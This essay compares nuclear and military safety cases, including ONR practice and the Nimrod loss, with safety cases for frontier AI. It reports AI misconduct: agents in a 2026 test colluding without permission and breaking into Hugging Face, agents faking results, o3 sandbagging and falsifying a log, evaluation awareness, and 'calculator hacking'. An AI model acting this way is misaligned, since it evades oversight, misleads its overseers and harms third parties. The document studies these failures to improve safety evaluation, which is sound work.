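British practice relies more on continuous questioning than on a formal hearing. ONR can assess a reactor design before or during an application for a licence to build it on a particular site. This process is called Generic Design Assessment, and *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) is ONR's technical guidance for it. The company that submits the design has to make the case for it, and ONR's inspectors challenge that case in twenty technical areas, from chemistry to human factors.

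ONR recommends that the company provide a fault schedule early on. This table lists each fault the designers have considered, how often they expect it, what would happen if nothing intervened, which safety functions would be needed, and which equipment or people would perform them. An inspector can quickly check it for gaps. A fault with nothing in the last column has no protection, and equipment that appears in every row deserves a closer look.

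The early questioning leads companies to change their designs when they may still be able to revise drawings instead of rebuilding. ONR reports that every company that had been through the process by 2019 had to modify how it ranked equipment by importance to safety, which determines the standards to which it builds each item. Companies that began with an American two-tier ranking had to change the most.

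ONR can also set hold points between project stages, and the operator may not pass one until ONR is satisfied. After the safety case for construction, a new plant typically needs another before engineers test the systems without radioactive material, and another before they test with it. Each stage gives ONR new evidence. For instance, ONR expects the operator to show that the plant as built meets the safety criteria, which nobody can check from a design.

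Inspectors cannot examine every claim, so they take samples. ONR's *LC 14*, an inspection guide issued in January 2026, advises them to look first at the operator's history with safety cases and to use any persistent weaknesses to decide what to examine closely. They sample the operator's written procedures, then talk to authors, reviewers and maintenance staff to find out whether people follow those procedures.

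Sampling tends to find widespread problems but often misses isolated ones. If a case covers a hundred hazards and the analysis of one is badly wrong, an inspector who picks ten hazards at random has a 10% chance of seeing the error. The operator therefore has to do most of the checking itself.

ONR expects the most important documents to be reviewed by people from outside the groups that wrote the case and run the plant. The case then goes to the operator's Nuclear Safety Committee for advice. The operator decides which documents need this treatment based on the hazard, including the harm that could follow if the work were badly conceived or done. It may not use its estimate of the risk, which comes from the case under review.

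ONR wants operators to treat producing safety cases like a high-reliability engineered system, with known ways of failing and defences against each. It also tells inspectors to check that operators have learned from outside reviews, and gives the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod as its example.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the Board of Inquiry found the most probable cause was fuel that escaped during refuelling and touched an exposed part of a hot duct. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

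The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written under contract to the Ministry of Defence. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to lead an independent investigation, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. Haddon-Cave later wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case had taken four years, cost several hundred thousand pounds, and declared the aircraft safe.

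BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73 but had not properly assessed it. According to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The safety case reached its conclusion without a finished assessment of H73, rather than through a faulty argument that the duct was safe.

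The Ministry's representatives nevertheless signed the case off during a PowerPoint presentation. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read the whole case had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

A very crude check could have stopped the Nimrod safety case from being accepted. The customer could have counted the open entries in the hazard list without understanding aircraft fuel systems. Even random sampling would have worked. If 40 of 100 hazards are open, an inspector who picks ten at random will miss all the open ones less than once in two hundred attempts. The customer must either not have looked at the hazard list or not have minded what was in it.

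The Nimrod safety case failed partly because people already believed the aircraft was safe. It had flown for thirty years, and the review found that writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. Those thirty years were behavioural evidence, like an AI model's clean test record. They were a poor guide to safety in 2006 because the aircraft were by then older, flying more operations and harder to maintain. People should have treated the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as a warning, but they had grown used to them.

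The Ministry was also under pressure to save money. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave describes a target of cutting the military logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years. An airworthiness team had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience. BAE Systems accepted in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) that it had not properly followed its own procedures, and apologised.

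### What was wrong with safety cases generally

Haddon-Cave identified a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long, obscurely written and out of proportion to the risks, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The Ministry routinely hired consultants to write them who had little practical knowledge of the equipment and might never have seen it, while the people who flew and repaired it contributed little or nothing.

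Safety cases for older aircraft had their own problems. Their writers searched through decades of design paperwork and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration. Once finished, the cases went unused.

The remaining shortcomings are about purpose. Authors wrote cases to comply with a rule and set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, so they seldom asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked whether the authors had followed the process. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, saying that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. ONR's sampling of procedures could have the same weakness if its specialists did not also assess the technical content.

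Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, called *Are Safety Cases Working?* Kelly describes seven traps:

- **The apologetic safety case:** the authors make excuses for a flaw because admitting it would mean an expensive redesign.
- **The document-centric view:** people aim to produce a document and lose sight of the argument. Kelly thinks this is the biggest trap.
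- **The approximation to the truth:** the authors claim to have dealt with every hazard, and refer readers to a hazard log that tells a messier story.
- **The prescriptive safety case:** writing the case has become routine, and a mass of detail hides the lack of a convincing argument.
- **Shelf-ware:** the case is so hard to find or read that nobody uses it.
- **An imbalance of skills:** the organisation has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge one.
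- **The illusion of pictures:** a large, colourful diagram of claims and evidence makes the argument look stronger than it is.

The Nimrod safety case fell into most of these traps, and the third describes hazard H73 almost exactly. A diagram would not have helped. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams that were yards long, and warns that people find false comfort in complexity.

He made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. He wanted the armed forces to write their own cases, keep them short, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, the current manual for British military aircraft, has a chapter on the Nimrod's failings and Kelly's traps. Moving the work in-house should bring in people who know the equipment, but it doesn't make them more critical of it.

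### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the more basic fault is asking anyone to argue that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned that people given this task will look for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlook evidence against it. This is confirmation bias, and honest, competent engineers are as prone to it as anyone. Leveson would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous instead.

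Nimrod fits her description well, since the people who wrote its safety case reached their conclusion before doing the analysis. But her objection does not settle the matter, because a company that wants to sell or operate something will be biased in its favour under any regime. A structured argument at least makes the company write down its reasons, so critics can challenge them one at a time.

Supporters of safety cases have tried to make that attack part of the method by searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed one version at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In their approach, assessors gain confidence in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and eliminating them, and more favourable evidence adds little if the doubts remain.

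Someone might have claimed, for example, that a Nimrod would not catch fire at the hot duct because none had in thirty years. A reviewer at the time could have disputed the claim directly, since these aircraft leaked fuel and part of the duct was exposed. They could have questioned the evidence, because crews might not have reported every near miss if they regarded leaks as normal. They could also have accepted the thirty-year record but denied that it supported the conclusion, since the aircraft were by then older and used more heavily.

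The Ministry accepted the case even though H73 was already in the log as an open question, so recording doubts is not enough. The method also needs a rule that either nobody may sign while a serious defeater remains unanswered, or a named person must accept the risk and explain why.

Who searches for defeaters also matters. Authors checking their own work may pick defeaters that they can easily answer. An internal reviewer of the British kind will be less attached to the argument and will know the plant, but may still depend on the same employer. OpenAI's reviewers belong to its own organisation, so they are at best in this position. The opponents of Yucca Mountain had every reason to look for fatal flaws, and their contentions were in effect defeaters. However, the hearing could last for years, and a determined opponent could try to prolong it. For a hazard as large as a reactor or a repository,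 some form of both internal review and challenge by opponents seems worthwhile.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues reported little evidence beyond practitioners' favourable opinions, and Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers offered opinions or explained how to write a safety case, without testing whether it worked. Haddon-Cave documented one of the worst examples, yet still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. His opinion carries weight because he had good reason to reject the method, but he offers no accident figures.

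Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry averages one every twenty years, and safety cases halve that rate. If disasters occur independently, the chance of twenty years without one rises from about 37% to about 61%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore not show whether the safety cases had worked or the industry had been lucky. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after a catastrophe, as Britain did offshore after Piper Alpha, when companies have other reasons to become more careful.

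We cannot tell from the Nimrod crash whether safety cases generally prevent accidents, because investigators study the safety cases of aircraft that crash, not those that successfully prevented a fire.

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that scrutiny of a safety case can change a design. In ONR's experience with the ranking of equipment, such scrutiny repeatedly led to design changes before construction. It is not known how many accidents those changes will prevent.

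## Can an AI safety case cover every hazard that matters?

The Nimrod's fire hazard was at least in the log, but a hazard that nobody lists is much harder for a reviewer to notice. Nuclear operators reduce the chance of missing a hazard by defining the plant's boundary, listing its operating modes, searching systematically for faults and using decades of operating records.

### How a nuclear case earns the word "complete"

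A power station is a fixed set of equipment on one site, so its operator can state exactly which parts a case covers. The operator then lists every mode in which the plant will run. In its risk analysis for the British version of the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, EDF Energy covers every mode from full power to refuelling shutdowns with at least one fuel element still in the reactor vessel. The analysis leaves out hazards such as fires and earthquakes but names the chapter that deals with them, so a reader can check whether the two chapters leave any hazard out.

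The next step is to search for faults. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), another guide for inspectors, describes how. The operator identifies initiating faults, which are unplanned departures from how equipment is specified to work, caused by a defect, an outside event or a human mistake. For each one, analysts work out what could happen next under pessimistic assumptions, for example that one of the safety measures also fails and that no ordinary equipment happens to help. This analysis covers faults that would have serious consequences if nothing intervened and that the operator expects more often than once in 100,000 years. Other methods deal with rarer faults.

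Analysts don't have to model every variation of a fault. A cooling pipe could leak at many different rates, but if calculations show which leak is worst, a plant that can withstand that leak can withstand the others.

The operator records each fault and its protection in a fault schedule. EDF Energy's *Fault and Protection Schedule* for the EPR has its own 58-page sub-chapter. To estimate failure rates, analysts also use what ONR calls "real life performance data", such as records of how often a type of pump fails to start. Operators also have to review the analysis periodically, because a plant may wear out, be modified or be put to a use its designers never considered.

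### The same four things for a general-purpose model

An AI developer that hosts a model on its own servers can draw the boundary of its safety case around the model, the software around it and the people with access to it. That boundary disappears if the developer lets people download the model. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The supplier may update the model without notice, so the company is no longer running the system it assessed.

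A developer can also list a model's operating modes, such as training, internal testing, internal research, public chat and agent work, in which the model uses tools to carry out tasks. But a user can put the model to a new use by typing a different request, whereas a nuclear operator has to amend its safety case before running the plant in a new mode.

Fault analysis is harder to transfer to AI. A fault is a departure from specified behaviour, and nobody has written a full specification for a general-purpose model. So if an agent finds an unexpected way to complete a task, the developer has to decide afterwards whether that was ingenuity or a fault.

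Companies have little operating experience with any one model because they replace their models within months. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has started to collect incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These records help developers see what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. Without a rate, developers can't apply a cut-off like one in 100,000 years.

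### Hazards nobody listed

Most developers start from a fixed list of risks in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the lists of twelve companies. Meta had two entries, one for cybersecurity and one for chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind had five: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Cohere listed different kinds of risks, including malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation.

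The lists probably differ mainly because companies disagree about which risks deserve attention. Some of the differences reflect different products, but the leading general-purpose models can do many of the same things. A short list concentrates effort on the worst outcomes. But if manipulation is missing from the list, readers cannot tell whether the company considered it and rejected it or never thought of it. The NRC dealt with this problem at Yucca Mountain by requiring a technical basis for leaving a hazard out.

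A list can also include risks that nobody has analysed properly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control (people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model). OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It describes its risk levels for loss of control the same way, except those for AI that improves itself. These entries are a little like the "Open" ones in the Nimrod log, although OpenAI tells its readers that they are unfinished.

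### A structured search for hazards

The frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards. Mylius (2025) reviewed several of them in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and found no description of a systematic method. He tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

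Many older methods ask how each component could break. STPA also looks for accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous. Mylius applied it to a company that uses an AI agent for research on its private code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The company wants to stop the agent from sending that code to outsiders. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody will accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius named six losses, including stolen intellectual property and a breach of the law, and started from 18 hazards.
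2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows the people, teams and programs involved, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask four questions about each command. Could it lead to a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time?
4. Work out why each of those things might happen.

One command in the diagram shuts the agent down, and the question about timing raises the possibility that the responsible team gives it too late. Mylius suggests this could happen because there is commercial pressure to finish the research, the security staff lack the authority to overrule the team's leaders, and the team believes that closer monitoring will be enough. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, the software tells the agent to clear its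 memory and nobody checks that it has.

A list of dangerous model capabilities would probably include none of these, since they mostly concern the company and the software around the model. That is the best argument for using something like STPA. But the trial was small. Mylius followed only one of the 18 hazards through to the end, and only four of the many unsafe commands. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems.

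Mylius anticipates the objection that STPA takes too much time and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the time required is acceptable, but Google made that judgement in hindsight and about the reliability of ordinary software.

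STPA is limited in a more basic way, because the analyst asks the four questions only about commands in the diagram. The search is therefore complete only if the diagram is. Mylius also took his 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed the company already had. STPA helped him find causes of those hazards, but it would not necessarily have helped him find hazards that the threat model had missed.

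Lee and colleagues classify the parts of AI safety cases into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and provide templates for combining them. A claim may assert that a system has some property, set a limit that it must respect, or concern what it can do. People who use this scheme to write a safety case might notice that they have test results for a limit but no evidence from actual use.

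The scheme does not specify which hazards the claims should address. In the process Lee and colleagues describe, those hazards are identified in a separate risk assessment. They tried the approach on an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. The trial illustrates how to organise a case, but such a system has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model.

### Configurations nobody tested

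Suppose a developer has listed every hazard correctly and can trust every test result. It still has to decide which versions of the system to test. Imagine a model with ten optional tools, such as a web browser and a code editor. Each can be on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. Customers use the model in four scaffolds, 20 languages and five fine-tuned versions, and they run it as a single copy, in tens or in hundreds. That makes:

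1,024 × 4 × 20 × 5 × 3 = 1,228,800 configurations.

If testing each one took an hour, testing them all would take 140 years on one machine, or about seven weeks on a thousand. An eleventh tool would double the total. These numbers are invented but not unreasonably large, and they leave out differences in what users ask for.

Software testers can reduce such numbers by choosing tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. This example would need about a hundred tests, because 20 languages and five versions make 100 pairs and the testers can vary the other settings within the same tests. The tests would cover every hazard that depends on only two settings, but they could easily miss one that requires four or five.

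The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been a danger of that kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several conditions that contributed to it. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents most responsible were also using exceptionally high reasoning effort, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products.

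The agents were also supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. They achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Testing agents one at a time would have revealed little about this cooperation.

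OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. Running the same model with ChatGPT's scaffold (the software around the model) and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is good news for ChatGPT users, but it also means that a developer cannot assume a result from one configuration holds in another.

Nuclear analysts avoid this multiplication by finding a worst case that covers the others. AI developers try to do the same by removing a model's safeguards and measuring the most it can do. However, OpenAI treats any single such measurement as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better scaffolds and techniques. It therefore adds a safety margin, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but the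 developer has to guess how large the margin should be, because it has no equivalent of the nuclear engineer's calculation that no leak is worse than the one analysed.

### Life stages left out of the case

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to explain, before the risk exists, how the operator will control each hazard. At a new reactor, the nuclear risk begins when radioactive material arrives. For an AI model, a reasonable equivalent is when it first gets tools that can affect anything outside its own text. That now happens during training, long before release.

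The Hugging Face break-in shows what a safety case can miss if it starts at release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

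In early July OpenAI found that agents had compromised one of its internal services. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

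OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. A safety case for those products could therefore have been entirely correct even though another company was harmed.

A longer list of risks would not have fixed this. OpenAI's framework, published two months earlier, already included loss of control, such as a model evading its developer's controls, and its definition of risk covered harm from a model's development. But OpenAI applied the assessment process to models it had deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", and a research prototype undergoing a test probably did not count as deployed. Under OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, models with "High" capability needed security controls during development, but full safeguards only before deployment. OpenAI required safeguards against the associated risks during development only for models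 that reached the next level, "Critical".

Mylius's analysis had nearly anticipated this accident the year before. One of his 18 hazards was an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels, and one of his unsafe commands was a shutdown that comes too late. However, he analysed only deployment, not earlier work such as testing. Anyone applying the same four questions to OpenAI's tests would have had to ask what would happen if staff failed to stop a run in time. They might still have missed the contact between agents, because a diagram of the system as OpenAI designed it would have shown the agents as isolated.

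OpenAI ran the tests to find out which safeguards a product would need. It switched some safeguards off to see what the models could do, so the tests were in some ways more dangerous than the product. Safety tests can be dangerous in other industries too. The Chernobyl reactor, for example, exploded during one in 1986. British nuclear operators normally need a separate safety case before they test a new plant with radioactive material, and AI developers could write a short one for each type of dangerous test.

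Before the break-in, OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After studying the incident, OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. METR did not check this estimate.

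METR's investigation also had gaps in scope. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of training, the stage in which the behaviour began.

### Does a case have to be complete?

Someone from the nuclear industry might reply that no safety case has ever covered everything. Regulators allow operators to set aside very rare faults, and they accept unfinished lists at early stages. ONR's *UK ABWR fault studies Step 2 assessment executive summary*, which covers a Japanese reactor design, shows that ONR looked for a list of initiating faults and a commitment to extend it at that step. When ONR assessed a small Rolls-Royce reactor, it examined whether the company's method for identifying faults was adequate.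 Regulators also change their own expectations, as ONR did when it revised its safety principles on floods, earthquakes and other hazards after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

On this view, completeness requires a declared scope, a reasoned search for hazards within that scope and a rule for handling new hazards. AI developers could provide all of these. They could start the scope at the first training run in which a model uses tools, and list the configurations they have assessed. For the search, Mylius recommends that developers describe their hazard analysis method in their frameworks so that outsiders can judge it.

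OpenAI already has parts of a rule for new hazards. Under its framework, it records the foreseeable conditions in which its justification for a model might no longer hold. Since the break-in, it has also expected staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Stopping is now the default, provided that somebody classifies the alert as serious enough.

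This is a good reply to anyone who would reject AI safety cases because they cannot list every hazard, but it works less well for systems whose abilities are discovered after release. Reactor designers may overlook a way for an accident to start, but they know how much radioactive material is inside, so they can build containment for it without predicting every cause. AI developers have no equivalent figure, because new prompts or fine-tuning can reveal abilities that their tests did not. A hazard missing from the safety case could therefore be worse than any hazard in it.

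A rule for new hazards also works only if someone recognises the hazard. OpenAI's team saw agents exchanging messages in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that led to the discovery of the break-in. The leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

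Recognizing a hazard quickly helps only if the developer can still act on it. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it, remove a tool or block a use that the case does not cover. It can honestly call a case complete for the configurations it has assessed, as long as it keeps the model within those configurations and revises the case when they change. A company that releases a model for download cannot enforce any limits, so it would have to show that the model is incapable of serious harm in every configuration anyone might build. Testing cannot show that if each result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

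## Can a model's behaviour in tests be adequate evidence?

Suppose a developer limits its safety case to configurations it has tested, and the model behaved well in every test. The developer still has to argue from that record to what the model will do in use. The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The trials were independent of one another.
- The test inputs were representative of what the model will meet in use.
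- The testers brought out the most the model can do.
- The graders judged every response correctly.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Engineers who test a pump make similar assumptions, but they can take the last one for granted, because a pump works the same way on a test rig as in a power station.

### How much a clean record can show

Even if all five assumptions hold, a model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

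| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the tests alone cannot show this. One failure in the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Ten thousand failures a day might be tolerable if each is a rude reply, but not if each is a usable recipe for a pathogen.

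Developers cannot realistically run enough tests to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. Clymer and colleagues used a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over the deployment as an illustrative target. If the deployment lasts a year and any single use could cause the catastrophe, showing that a model meets this target would take 3,000 years' worth of traffic without a catastrophe, or about 11 trillion trials.

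Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to a summary of the study, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure if each mile is treated as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

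Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety. It works better for more frequent harms, such as injuries. RAND testimony put the 2015 injury rate at 78 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

Software engineers had this argument earlier. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took it up because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/n rule, one machine would have to run for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they argued that engineers may sometimes be able to build software this reliable but can prove that they have even less often. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports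 that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is learns little from a series of tests without failures. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Aerospace engineers can use design calculations to make a better initial estimate, but AI developers have few such calculations.

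### Independence, grading and elicitation

Three thousand trials often provide much less evidence than three thousand independent trials would. Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts and runs each 30 times. If the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the developer has evidence about only 100 situations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts, so that 30 similar answers do not count as 30 independent observations.

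Grading errors also weaken the bound. If graders notice only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate. Developers often use another model as the grader because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. The grader checks for specified kinds of misbehaviour and may miss others. It may also need access to the tested model's reasoning to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

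Elicitation matters most in an inability argument, because one success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, while many failures may only mean that testers haven't found the right prompt or scaffold. The safety margins that developers add to allow for imperfect elicitation generally assume that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have studied cases in which a model's behaviour in tests is not adequate evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes a test in which a model answers questions after learning that a high score would block its deployment. OpenAI's o3 model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples at an intermediate stage of its training and in 10.8% by its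 release. A developer who assumed that those wrong answers showed the limits of the model's ability would underestimate it.

Fine-tuning on correct answers should help, because it pushes the model towards success whatever caused its earlier failures. But for the most dangerous tasks, developers have only safe proxies to train on.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

Testers usually write prompts by hand or choose ones likely to cause trouble. These prompts are useful for discovering how a model fails under pressure, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

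Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative sample at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that graders marked as bad to forecast how often the model would give bad replies after release. Once the model was released, they checked the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

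They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Most forecasts of the rate were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The method did less well on GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the results. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most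 of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that they can change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. A third model, shown a real run and a simulated one, did little better than chance at telling them apart.

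A simulation based on old conversations is probably the best behavioural evidence available for an ordinary chatbot. It may be adequate for common failures, but not for rare ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about once a day. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will attempt once a new model makes it possible.

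### Tests that a model can recognise

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model could tell their simulations from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

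Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model can recognise a test, when it thinks about being tested during the test, and when it changes its behaviour as a result. A model may do the first without doing the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these was measured. A safety case needs evidence about the effect on behaviour, which is the hardest to obtain.

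Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a model can become aware that it is being tested without being trained to do so. They studied part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before safety training, aimed only to improve capabilities, and included no alignment tests. Over this period, the share of alignment test samples in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers saw a broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight grow in later models too. They suspect that training reinforces this habit because working out what a grader rewards helps a model score well.

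A model's reasoning about being tested can change the test's result. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model took more covert actions when this reasoning was suppressed and fewer when it was added. The researchers had also trained models against covert behaviour, which made them more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction in covert behaviour may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

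Models that are aware of being tested do not always behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 often reasoned about oversight and misbehaved anyway, sometimes because it had misjudged what the test rewarded. A high rate of test awareness therefore casts doubt on a result, but does not show whether the test overstates or understates how well the model behaves.

A model that rarely mentions being tested is not much more reassuring. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the intermediate stage and the released model, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer compares how often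 Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, but warns that a model's failure to mention a test does not show that it is unaware of the test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

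### The evaluation differential

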